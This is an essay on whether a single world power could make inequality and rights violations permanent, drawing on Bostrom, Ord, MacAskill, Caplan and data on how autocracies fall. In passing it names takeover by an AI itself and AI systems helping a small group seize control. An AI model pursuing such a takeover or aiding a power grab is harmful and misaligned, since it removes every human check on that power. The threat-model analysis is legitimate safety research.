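# Could a Single World Power Make Inequality and Rights Violations Permanent?

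## What a singleton is, and what it means for an order to be locked in

A singleton is a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this sense in the early 2000s, borrowing it from mathematics, where a singleton is a set with only one member. No singleton has ever existed. The largest empires all had neighbours they could not conquer, and the world today has nearly two hundred sovereign states. Researchers who study the long-term future still take the idea seriously, because new technology could make a singleton both possible and very hard to remove. If it were oppressive or left most people poor, the oppression and poverty might last as long as humanity does.

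The worry that a single world power could make inequality and rights violations permanent combines the idea of a singleton, which concerns where power is held, with the idea of lock-in, in which some feature of the world becomes fixed and stays that way. Either can occur without the other, and much confusion comes from assuming that a world government would automatically be permanent.

### Bostrom's definition

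In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) lists two powers that the agency at the top would have. It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world parliament whose members could ignore it or walk out would lack both powers. Even a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach.

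Under this definition, the agency could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (an AI far more capable than any human) that nobody else was strong enough to thwart. Bostrom also describes a case with no ruler, in which a moral code tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow the code and can detect and punish those who don't, holdouts do better by joining, so it spreads to everyone. If the code prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour across world society, the code and its followers together form a singleton.

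In each of these cases, the singleton can solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is sensible for itself and everybody ends up worse off, as in an arms race. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that one could contain an enormous variety of people pursuing their own goals, much as a liberal democracy does. He counts avoiding extreme inequality among the possible benefits. If the alternative is that one state or clique gains a decisive technological lead and takes the world's resources, a singleton set up beforehand might share them out more fairly. His main fear is that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. When a single state goes bad, only one country suffers, and other states remain to compete with it or take in its refugees.

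The definition also doesn't require a singleton to be permanent. Bostrom writes only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop far enough to stop internal challenges from emerging. A world republic could be safe from rebellion while its voters still replaced the government every four years. An agency that has the power to prevent threats at one time could also lose it later.

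### Whether one will form, and how

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls it an open question but thinks it more likely true than not. He starts from the historical trend toward larger political units. People organised first in bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they have since added regional alliances and international bodies. If this trend continues, it ends in a single unit. He also expects technologies such as reliable lie detection, better surveillance and AI to make central control easier, and he thinks support for a singleton could grow as the problems that only a singleton can solve become more pressing.

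The argument from historical trends is weaker than the argument from technology. The United Nations was founded in the twentieth century, but the European colonial empires also broke up in that century, and the number of sovereign states rose. The argument from technology is older than Bostrom. Hans Morgenthau, a founding figure in the study of international relations, argued in *Politics Among Nations* that ancient empires failed to conquer and keep their whole world because they lacked the means, which modern weapons, transport and communications provide. But Bostrom notes that technology could also make a centrally controlled singleton harder to form, for example through wider use of cryptography.

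A singleton could form in roughly three ways. One is for a state or company to gain such a lead in a powerful technology that it can stop everyone else from catching up, by force if necessary. Bostrom's candidates for that technology are AI and molecular nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom.

Whether a modest lead could grow that large depends on the kind of growth. If two economies both grow by 10 per cent a year and one starts 10 per cent bigger, it will still be 10 per cent bigger a century later. But the percentage lead widens if growth speeds up with size, as it might if a larger economy could run more AI researchers, who in turn made it grow faster. Suppose that each country's yearly growth rate is 10 per cent multiplied by its current size, with the follower starting at size 1 and the leader at 1.1. Then dY/dt = 0.1Y², and a country of starting size Y₀ reaches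 Y₀ / (1 − 0.1·Y₀·t) after t years.

| Year | Follower | Leader | Leader as a multiple of follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 10 | 110 | 11 |

The two countries look close for most of that time, and then the leader pulls far ahead. The follower keeps growing and is ten times richer by year nine than it was at the start, but by then it is small beside the leader. The equation shouldn't be taken too literally, since it makes the leader's economy infinite about a month after year nine, which is impossible. It also assumes that the two countries share nothing. In practice, followers copy methods, hire away engineers and buy the leader's products, all of which narrows the gap.

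In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Tom Davidson argues that the leading country could come to produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output if growth kept accelerating for long enough after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human). It would then hold what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a large enough lead to dominate the world completely, without having attacked anyone or broken any international norm. Davidson says the country would have to be trying hard to pull ahead. He also sets aside the possibility that its rivals would use military force before it gained that lead, which is a major limitation of the argument.

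The next route begins when a small group seizes control of its own country, possibly using AI systems to do work for which earlier plotters needed soldiers and officials. That country then comes to dominate the rest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from the more familiar one of takeover by the AI itself. From the outside, this route could look just like conquest by a leading nation, but the two differ in how many people at the top have a say.

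The last route is voluntary union. States might merge their authority because they feared the consequences of staying separate. Bostrom notes that the two most ambitious attempts at limited world government, the League of Nations and the United Nations, each followed a world war, and he suggests that another catastrophe could speed up the move toward union. Such a union would presumably start with a constitution and some protections for its weaker members, who would have bargained for them, but those protections might not survive once no member could leave.

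### Three definitions of lock-in

Social scientists used the term "lock-in" before anyone applied it to the far future. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of debates about AI risk, describes it as the way established choices become difficult to reverse, often because of sunk costs, routines and the trouble of getting everyone to switch at once. The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example. This kind of lock-in is a nuisance that a determined government could end.

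Writers on the long-term future mean something much stronger by "lock-in", though they disagree about exactly what. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) says in *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival and potential, that lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. This is close to the ordinary meaning of the term.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define it differently in *AGI and Lock-in*. They call a feature of the world locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer outcomes remain at all likely. A locked-in feature can still change, so a society that had settled into an endless cycle of boom and bust would count, as long as that cycle was now the expected outcome.

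MacAskill discusses both approaches in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He thinks the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* is the best available, but he would rather use the term "persistent path-dependence" than "lock-in". An effect is persistently path-dependent if history could easily have gone another way without it, and if it can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole lifetime. He adds a third condition, that the effect should predictably change how good or bad we expect the future to be, because he wants to know which events are worth trying to influence.

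These definitions differ on whether an order is locked in when its ruler could change it but never will. Suppose a secure world dictator who will never die maintains a law that denies a tenth of humanity any legal rights. She could repeal it tomorrow, but she doesn't intend to, and nothing will ever persuade her. If lock-in means that change is impossible, the law is apparently not locked in, because she can repeal it whenever she likes. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill regards cases like this as central examples of what people are worried about, and takes them as a reason not to define lock-in as the impossibility of change.

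Ord's wording still works if it means impossible for the tenth without rights, since for them change is as impossible as anything could be. But the law then lasts only as long as the dictator's attitude does. The uncertainty definition handles this more directly, because under it the law is locked in if it is very unlikely that she, or anyone who might replace her, will ever repeal it. A case for permanence therefore has to show both that nobody can force a change on the ruler and that the ruler won't choose one, but many arguments about world dictatorship address only the first.

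The uncertainty definition has weaknesses too. "Notable" and "much less" are matters of degree, and Forethought acknowledges in its essay that no bright line separates lock-in from weaker kinds of path-dependence. The definition also doesn't specify whose uncertainty counts. Taken literally, it implies that historians could lock in a feature of the world just by learning more about it. It is presumably meant to cover only changes in the world itself that would narrow any well-informed observer's expectations.

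### What exactly stays the same

"The regime became permanent" could refer to at least four things: a ruler, an institution, a set of values, or a distribution of resources.

A ruler's values can change while she stays in power. A dictator who lived for ten thousand years might change her mind after three hundred. Forethought's essay allows that even a global dictatorship need not settle the future, because the dictator might later give up power or think hard about her own values. It describes both as less likely than one might hope, since a dictator need never meet an opposing argument. Values can also outlive every ruler and state that held them. Christianity survived the Roman Empire that adopted it and passed into kingdoms that the emperors would have considered barbarian.

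Institutions can persist while what they do changes completely. The British monarchy has lasted for centuries but has lost nearly all of its power, and the United States Constitution once accommodated slavery and now forbids it. The distribution of resources can also stay the same without anybody defending it on principle. A family may keep its land through a change of dynasty and a change of religion because each new government finds it convenient to leave landowners alone.

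Which of these has been fixed matters a great deal to the people at the bottom. A permanent ruler who softens with age is better for them than a long line of short-lived tyrants who all believe the same thing. For this reason MacAskill concentrates on values, which he considers much more important than whether a particular individual or regime survives. *AGI and Lock-in* calls the extreme case global value lock-in. All the powerful actors in a civilisation hold values from a narrow subset of those that might have prevailed, and none of them is at all likely to adopt values from outside it. That could happen without a singleton if several great powers all agreed. But concentrating on values can lead one to overlook how land is distributed. An unequal distribution might persist under rulers who mildly disapprove of it but never act.

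### Ord's unrecoverable dystopia

Ord classifies existential catastrophes, the events that destroy humanity's long-term potential, by what they lock in. Extinction locks in a world without people, and unrecoverable collapse locks in a world without civilisation. In the remaining kind, unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

Ord divides these dystopias by who wants them. In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants the world as it is and imposes it on everyone else. The EA Forum's entry on dystopia, which explains Ord's scheme, gives Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as the fictional model and North Korea as arguably a real, local example. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the world as it is, but nobody can escape it. In an example the entry takes from the blogger Scott Alexander, everyone must give themselves strong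 electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anybody who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the arrangement but complies for fear of the others. In a desired dystopia, most inhabitants wrongly approve of the world they live in. One example might be a caste society whose lowest members have learned to think their treatment is fair.

A bad singleton would most naturally be enforced, but it could also be self-enforcing. Alexander's shock society has no tyrant, and if it covered the whole world, its rules would come close to Bostrom's self-enforcing code. This shows that a society can solve coordination problems badly.

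Ord also sets a very high threshold for dystopia, since the world must have little or no value. A world in which most people live well but a minority has no rights, or in which a few families own nearly everything, is far better than that, so it could be permanently unjust without being a dystopia in his sense. The EA Forum entry points out that where one draws the line depends partly on one's moral theory. A classical utilitarian might call a future dystopian even if everyone in it always lived like today's most privileged people, because much more happiness had been possible. It would be odd for the badness of permanent oppression to depend on that dispute.

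### How long is permanent?

People use "permanent" for very different lengths of time. An order that lasted a few centuries would be permanent for anyone alive at its start, and for their grandchildren. Forethought's essay describes minds that might keep the same values for millions of years. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *Weak point in “most important century”* discusses the idea that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. He calls this one of the weakest points in his own series of essays, and describes his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

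In MacAskill's strict sense, an order is permanent if it lasts for a large part of whatever time civilisation has left. An order's hazard rate is the chance that it ends in a given year, provided it has lasted until then. The longer civilisation goes on, the lower this rate must be for the order to count as permanent. At a constant hazard rate of 1 per cent, an order has an even chance of surviving about 69 years. For an even chance of surviving a thousand years, the rate must fall to about 0.07 per cent, and for a million years, to less than one in a million. A very effective police state might last 69 years and perhaps, with luck, a thousand. To last a million, it would need to have removed nearly every cause that has ever brought down a government.

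## How oppressive regimes have ended so far

Oppressive governments have fallen to foreign armies, plots by insiders, popular uprisings, and the deaths of the rulers who held them together. Slower changes in technology and society have also left some unable to govern as they used to. Political scientists have counted most of these endings since the Second World War, and their counts are rather different from the popular picture, in which tyranny ends when the people rise up or the tyrant dies.

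### Rulers fall more often than regimes

In 1981 Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat, the president of Egypt, hoping to end the secular regime he led. Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's inner circle, took his place, and the same group went on governing by the same basic rules. In Iran, the regime did end when the Shah fell in 1979, but the clerics who replaced him built a new autocracy. After Zine Ben Ali fled Tunisia in 2011, members of the elite that had supported him helped set up a democracy, which lasted about ten years.

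*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. It defines a regime by the rules, many of them unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and who can influence policy. A regime ends when those rules change, even if another dictatorship immediately replaces it. By this definition, Iran has had two regimes since 1925, with no democracy in between.

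Only about 45 per cent of the leadership changes in these autocracies brought a change of regime, and more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes therefore led to democracy.

How long a regime lasts depends a good deal on its type. Geddes and colleagues found that in military dictatorships, the leader had a 16 to 20 per cent chance of losing power in any given year, and the regime had about a 13 per cent chance of ending. In monarchies, the chances were about 5 per cent for the leader and 2 per cent for the regime. The figures for leaders exclude natural deaths and foreign invasions. Across all types, leaders lasted about seven years on average before being ousted, and regimes lasted about twice as long. Even monarchies were far from permanent, since a regime with a 2 per cent chance of ending each year has only an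 even chance of lasting 34 years.

But a short-lived regime can belong to a long-lived system of oppression. In South Africa before 1994, white voters could replace their leaders in competitive elections, while the black majority could not vote. In Iran, one autocracy followed another. Geddes and colleagues warn that researchers who count only transitions to democracy will overestimate how long autocratic regimes last by about 100 per cent. But for people who have no rights under any of the regimes, the longer figure is probably the relevant one.

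### Defection by insiders

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik identified 316 dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by what he calls nonconstitutional means. He could establish how 303 of them lost it.

| How the dictator lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising removed him | 32 | 11% |
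| He stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| An assassin killed him | 20 | 7% |
| A foreign power intervened | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts all 205 removals by insiders as coups, whether or not the insiders were soldiers. By this definition, Leonid Brezhnev and his allies carried out a coup when they pushed out Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. The table omits dictators who died naturally or left through an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession, because Svolik wanted cases in which the ruler had most plausibly gone against his will. The two-thirds share removed by insiders is therefore a share of the dictators who were forced out, not of all dictators.

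Insiders are dangerous to dictators because dictators rarely control enough resources to govern alone. They need essential supporters, such as soldiers, police and officials. The ruler and his allies can promise to share power, but no independent court can enforce the promise, and either side may resort to violence. If the ruler breaks his promise, his allies' only effective response is to replace him.

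This threat works imperfectly. Plotters whose coup fails will probably be killed, so the ruler's allies may put up with it if he takes a little more power than they agreed to. He can then do it again from a stronger position. After several rounds the allies may be too weak to stop him, and he becomes what Svolik calls an established autocrat. Svolik expects this to happen rarely, but in all kinds of dictatorship. Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi all reached that position, and none fell to his inner circle. A stroke killed Stalin, a foreign army removed Saddam, and an uprising overthrew Qaddafi. Fidel Castro retired after ruling Cuba for half a century.

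Few personal dictators can expect as comfortable an exit as Castro's, which gives them a strong reason to hold on to power. According to Geddes and colleagues, 69 per cent of the ousted leaders of personalist regimes (those in which one man has wide discretion over policy and appointments) ended up in exile, in prison or dead, compared with 37 per cent in regimes run by a dominant party. Leaders fare better when democracy follows, but personalist leaders benefit less. After a transition to democracy, 80 per cent of party leaders escaped all three fates, compared with 36 per cent of personalist leaders. Personalist leaders leave behind no strong party or professional army that could hold a new government to a promise of immunity.

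Svolik's figures are therefore less encouraging than they look. Some dictators have already removed the most common threat to their rule by using secret police, without advanced technology. A successful coup also often replaces only the leader. The Communist Party governed the Soviet Union for another 27 years after Khrushchev's fall. Insiders do the most damage to a regime when they refuse to defend it against other opponents.

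### Popular revolt

Romania's revolution of 1989 depended on a refusal of that kind. After riots in the town of Timișoara, the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn them, and the crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on him. He offered higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to clear the square. Protests spread across the country, and the army stopped using force against them. Within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, and a firing squad executed him and his wife after a summary trial. Svolik reasonably uses the case to illustrate the threat from the masses, but the revolt might well have failed if the soldiers had kept shooting.

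The largest body of evidence on revolts comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who spent two years assembling data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Stephan and Chenoweth reported in 2008 that major nonviolent campaigns had succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth, who had studied terrorism and civil war, had suspected that only violence could achieve major political change, and they collected the data to test this (Harvard Gazette, 2019).

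In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) counts 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a national leadership or win independence for a territory. Of the 565 that had finished, about 51 per cent of the nonviolent ones and 26 per cent of the violent ones succeeded, meaning that they brought down the government or won independence within a year of their peak. Chenoweth argues that peaceful movements can recruit more people from more parts of society, and that large, varied movements are better at persuading a regime's supporters to desert it. In Serbia in 2000, for example, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, many white business owners publicly supported the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and sanctions.

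Nonviolent campaigns may succeed more often because people choose peaceful protest where the government is already weak. Chenoweth replies that they still do much better after allowing for the type of regime, its military capacity and how harshly it represses. Another selection problem is harder to deal with, because the data include only campaigns that grew big enough to count as mass campaigns. A police state that arrests every organiser before the first meeting is therefore left out. The success rates cover only governments that had already failed to prevent a mass movement from forming, so they can't be used to estimate the chances of revolt in a place like North Korea.

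Those rates have also fallen. In the 1990s, as many as 65 per cent of nonviolent revolutions succeeded. From 2010 to 2019, fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions and only 8 per cent of violent ones succeeded. In 2020 Chenoweth attributed the decline mostly to changes in the movements themselves. In the 1990s, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population at its peak, compared with only 1.3 per cent after 2010. Organisers had also come to rely too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes.

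Chenoweth's later work holds governments more responsible for the decline in movements' success. A 2022 article by Chenoweth finds that nonviolent campaigns' success rates were at their lowest in more than a century, and describes authoritarian counter-measures that had become standard over the previous 15 years. In April 2025 remarks included in Tech Policy Press' *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025), Chenoweth said that success rates for both peaceful and armed movements were declining at a pace not seen in 100 years, and that their opponents had become better at defeating them. This account seems more convincing, because if the problem were mainly that protesters had lost the ability to organize strikes, one wouldn't expect armed movements to be doing worse too.

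So autocracies have become harder to overthrow from below, even without a world government to help them. But this trend does not mean that such overthrows will stop. In a 2020 article, Chenoweth listed Syria among the especially resilient regimes, and noted that observers often think a regime immovable until it falls. In December 2024 rebels took Damascus after an offensive of less than two weeks, and much of the army that had fought for Bashar al-Assad since 2011 gave up without a serious fight.

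### Foreign intervention and wider change

Foreign intervention removed the ruler in only 16 of Svolik's 303 cases, but this count understates the influence of other states because it doesn't include the withdrawal of foreign protection. The communist governments of Eastern Europe relied on the Soviet army to keep them in power as a last resort, and they fell in 1989 once it was clear that Moscow wouldn't send it. Geddes and colleagues find that the number of dominant-party dictatorships dropped by about half around the end of the Cold War, and they link the rise and fall of these regimes to the support that the United States and the Soviet Union gave friendly dictators.

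Chenoweth is more doubtful about outside influence. One theory holds that autocrats with democratic patrons have to appear to respect human rights, and that Egypt's army was cautious in 2011 because the country depended on foreign aid. Chenoweth answers that patrons often have little leverage, that the United States helped install several dictators, and that mass participation and defections have historically mattered more than what foreign governments do. Both views could be partly right, since outside pressure may do little while a regime's soldiers are loyal but a great deal once they begin to waver.

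Removal by outsiders does not reliably lead to freedom either. Geddes and colleagues report preliminary evidence that a dictatorship is less likely to give way to democracy if it is forced from power or collapses violently.

Technological and social change is the hardest cause to count. Geddes and colleagues record the event that ended each regime, such as a lost election, a coup, an uprising, an insurgency or an invasion, and a gradual change like the spread of literacy can't be recorded that way. The best evidence for these slower causes is that regimes tend to fall in clusters. If the causes were purely local, collapses would be spread fairly evenly over the decades, but a great many came around 1989. Chenoweth suggests several things that might have helped nonviolent resistance spread, including easier access to foreign news, a growing expectation that governments should respect human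 rights, and large numbers of educated young people without jobs. These are plausible, but none is a measured effect, and governments can use new communications technology too.

### Does the ruler's death end the regime?

Many people regard death as the one limit no tyrant can escape. Stalin is said to have had a programme to make himself immortal, and the economist Bryan Caplan has estimated an 80 per cent chance that he would still be ruling Russia if it had worked. If death usually ends tyranny, a ruler who never aged, or an institution that never needed a successor, would be new and frightening.

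The evidence is that autocratic regimes usually survive a leader's death in office. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) argues that such deaths, unlike most changes of leader, do not create an opening for a change of regime. Their article *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (Good Authority, 2016) covers all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place the following year in 87 per cent of cases and five years later in 76 per cent, compared with 43 and 32 per cent after other kinds of exit. Coups were also rarer, occurring in 6 per cent of the years in which a leader died, against 32 per cent for other departures. When a death brought down the regime, another autocracy replaced it 70 per cent of the time.

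Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute this to the people who remain after a ruler's death. A coup or a revolt happens because powerful people are already discontented. When a ruler dies of natural causes in office, the people around him had chosen to keep supporting him, and they can protect their privileges by agreeing quickly on a replacement. For example, Islam Karimov, who had led Uzbekistan since independence in 1991, died in September 2016. His prime minister took over within days, bypassing the official whom the constitution named as interim leader, and no major upheaval followed.

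The contrast with other exits makes a ruler's death look less dangerous to the regime than it is, because many of those exits were themselves regime collapses. A fairer comparison is with autocracies in general. If they last about 14 years on average, then very roughly 7 per cent of them end each year, or 30 per cent over five years. After a ruler's death, 24 per cent ended within five years, which is no worse. But these regimes were presumably sturdier than most, since their leaders had held power for 16 years on average. The timing suggests that the death put them in some danger for a while. About 13 per cent had ended by the following year, and the survivors then ended at a rate of only about 3 per cent a year.

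A leader's death is most dangerous to a regime that depends on one person. Highly personalised dictatorships collapsed after 22 per cent of these deaths, compared with 6 per cent for dictatorships with a strong party, military or royal family to manage the succession. In Guinea, Sékou Touré died in 1984 after 26 years in power, and the army seized control before his party could settle on a successor. Still, most highly personalised dictatorships survived the leader's death. Research described in *A very grim portrait* (2023), a Meduza interview relating to Vladimir Putin's Russia, finds that personalist leaders who have been in office for 20 years most often leave by dying, and that their regimes usually outlive them.

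Rulers could make succession safer by naming an heir, but most are afraid to, because an heir can gather supporters and take over early. Hereditary monarchy partly solves this problem. The political scientists Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied European monarchies between 1000 and 1800 and found that fewer kings lost their thrones to rivals where the eldest son inherited. The nobility knew who would rule next, and the heir was usually young enough to wait. A regime can therefore solve much of its succession problem even if its rulers still die.

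There is some evidence on the other side. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared assassination attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed, reasoning that luck largely decides whether an attempt succeeds. They found that killing an autocrat made a move towards democracy more likely. This is a cleaner test than comparing natural deaths with coups. The finding may not apply to natural deaths, though, because an old ruler's illness often gives his inner circle time to prepare, which an assassination does not.

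Counting the regimes that survive a ruler's death also misses how much their treatment of people can improve afterwards. The Soviet regime outlived Stalin by 38 years, but his successors released most labour camp prisoners within a few years of his death. In Uzbekistan, Karimov's successor kept the political system but ended the systematic use of forced labour in the cotton harvest.

In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described estimating how much longer dictators would rule if they didn't age. He used existing databases of political leaders to fit a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method that here estimated how age affects a leader's chance of leaving power in a given period. When he modeled leaders who stayed young,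 their average time in power rose by four years, from about 12. He said most dictators fall to the "other scary people they surround themselves with" long before they would die of old age.

Sandberg called this "a little statistical model", and it is an informal estimate. It fits Svolik's data, in which 303 forced exits far outnumber 79 natural deaths. But an average is little help in judging whether a dictatorship could become permanent. A gain of four years could mean that every dictator lasts four years longer, or equally that 99 in a hundred fall when they would have anyway and the remaining one rules for another 400 years. Sandberg's own description makes a few very long reigns quite likely. He says that a new dictator's risk of losing power starts high, drops as he gets rid of his competitors, and rises slowly again later, partly because he is getting old. Without ageing, a ruler who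 had survived the early years might stay at low risk for a very long time.

The estimate also keeps every other danger at its past level. Every ruler in these data sets lived in a world of separate states, some of them hostile, and needed people to carry out his orders. Nobody has observed a regime without rivals abroad, or one whose machines could do the work of its soldiers and police. Ageing adds little to a dictator's risks as long as his generals are likely to remove him first, but it would be almost the only risk left if nobody could remove him.

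## What is lost when no state stands outside

Foreign armies have removed few dictators, but invasion is only one way other countries limit the damage a bad government can do. Bostrom lists several others in his paper on singletons and says none of them would operate in a bad singleton.

### Five checks that come from outside

A state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system falls behind its competitors, and its rulers must then reform or accept other countries' terms. Japan's shoguns, its military rulers, kept nearly all foreigners out from the 1630s and governed a society in which birth fixed a person's rank. After more than two centuries of this, American warships that Japan couldn't match arrived in 1853. The shogun's government signed humiliating treaties, and within fifteen years its domestic enemies had overthrown it. The new rulers wanted an army and industries that could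 hold off the West, and they soon abolished most of the old hereditary privileges.

Other states may also invade or intervene. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that took over Cambodia in 1975, caused the deaths of about a quarter of the population in less than four years and left hardly anyone able to resist. The Vietnamese army drove them from power in January 1979. Vietnam acted mainly because the Khmer Rouge had been raiding its territory, so Cambodians' rescue depended on a conflict between two governments.

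Emigration helps the people who get out, and it can deprive a regime of workers it needs. More than two and a half million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest in. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and thousands of East Germans escaped that way. The East German government, which also faced mass protests at home, opened the Wall within months. Emigration doesn't always weaken a regime, though, because the people who leave are often the ones most likely to oppose it. Castro let about 125,000 Cubans sail to Florida in 1980 and stayed in power.

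Technology and ideas from abroad can reach even a stagnant country. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan reports that critics of George Orwell say fax machines and photocopiers undermined communism, because people behind the Iron Curtain used them to learn about the outside world and organise resistance. But governments import technology too. Stalin's government hired American firms to design some of its largest factories.

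Lastly, a better society abroad can serve as a model for reform or revolution. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the legal scholar Ilya Somin suggests that the example of Spain and Portugal becoming democracies probably helped inspire the spread of democracy in Latin America in the 1980s and 1990s. This influence is hard to measure, but Caplan's whole argument depends on a version of it.

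### Caplan's totalitarian dilemma

Caplan writes about totalitarian regimes, autocracies that seek complete control over their subjects' public and private lives, usually in the name of an official ideology. His main cases are Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Maoist China. None of them stayed totalitarian for very long, and Caplan asks whether this was inherent in the system or just luck. He admits there is little evidence, since the collapses in the Soviet bloc were so closely connected that they effectively count as one case.

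Caplan takes his framework from Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which gives four ways for a ruling group to fall. Foreigners can conquer it, the masses can revolt, a discontented middle group can form beneath it, or the rulers can lose the confidence and will to govern. Orwell thought the rulers' state of mind ultimately determined whether they fell, and Caplan largely agrees.

Nazi Germany is the exception, since only military defeat ended it. Caplan says that Hitler had no serious opposition at home once he became dictator. Some of his officers did try to kill him in 1944, but Germany was already losing the war. Hitler's generals had favoured a less aggressive foreign policy, and Caplan sees every reason to think that he would have ruled for life if he had adopted one.

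Stalin and Mao ruled for life, but the system weakened under their successors. Khrushchev emptied most of the camps, readmitted many of Stalin's victims to the Party and allowed the dissident writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn to publish. Loyal communists were demoralised to hear from their own leaders that Stalin had been a tyrant. The men who removed Khrushchev stopped public discussion of the Party's past, but they didn't bring back mass killing. By 1985 the Party struggled to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to take over, and it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control. China changed faster. Mao died in 1976, and after a brief power struggle Deng Xiaoping privatised farming in all but name and began moving towards a market economy. The Party kept its dictatorship but let people lead fairly normal lives.

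Caplan argues that communism's failures don't by themselves explain why its regimes reformed, because those regimes were most secure when they were performing worst. Around 30 million people starved in Mao's Great Leap Forward, a forced drive to collectivise farming and build up industry, yet he remained in power. Conditions were comparatively good by the time the reforms began. Caplan thinks the new leaders could have carried on as before but were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to do so.

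Caplan thinks totalitarian leaders lost faith in their system mainly because richer and freer countries existed alongside theirs. News of how people lived in the West got in despite the censors, and senior officials were especially likely to see it for themselves. A regime could protect its officials from such comparisons by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But totalitarian countries are bad at growing and learning even when they can borrow ideas from abroad. Without those ideas they fall further behind, until a foreign power can remove the regime at little risk to itself. A totalitarian government therefore has to choose between exposing its future leaders to demoralising comparisons and falling behind its rivals. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma.

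A regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign prosperity for its officials to envy and no competitor to overtake it. It could stagnate safely, and stagnation might even make it more stable, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to apply than "avoid all change that might weaken us". Caplan therefore considers world government the most dangerous political development. He estimates a 5 per cent chance that a world tyranny will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years.

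This argument applies much less to ordinary dictatorships. Caplan notes that many of them provide reasonable prosperity, so their officials can travel without becoming disillusioned. A world regime that kept most people comfortable and denied rights only to a minority would have had little to fear from comparison with other countries, so it would gain less than a Stalinist regime from their absence.

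The rulers of a world state would also know about the past. The founders of the United States took the Roman Republic as one of their models about eighteen centuries after it fell. Caplan claims only that a world elite would have no *direct* evidence of a better way of life. To remove the indirect evidence too, the elite would have to control what everyone, including its own officials, knew about history.

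### Rival explanations of the Soviet collapse

Many American conservatives credit Ronald Reagan's military build-up, which the Soviet economy struggled to match, with bringing down the Soviet Union. Caplan replies on the economics website Econlib (2009) that a country with nuclear weapons and strict internal security could have carried on as before. Stalin, he says, would have responded to Reagan by staging show trials of "Reaganites". In a later post (2010), he argues that the Soviet Union fell because half-hearted communists were allowed to take over, and that Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power.

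According to ChinaFile's *The Anatomy of Collapse*, Gorbachev had less choice than this implies. The Soviets had lost a sixty-year competition with the West, and the regime would decline without drastic economic reform. Seventy years of Soviet rule had produced so much bureaucratic inertia and popular apathy that economic reform could not succeed without political reform. Even when things became difficult, he knew that turning back would be worse.

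Caplan may be right that a second Stalin could have held on through the decline. But most of these explanations for the Soviet collapse also depend on an outside world, so they are largely compatible with his conclusion. Without the United States there would have been no arms race to lose. Soviet citizens in 1985 lived far better than their parents had in 1950, and their standard of living seemed poor mainly in comparison with the West's. If the Soviet Union fell because it lost a competition, then a regime with no competitors would be safer, as Caplan says. Inertia and apathy are the exceptions, since a world regime could suffer from both.

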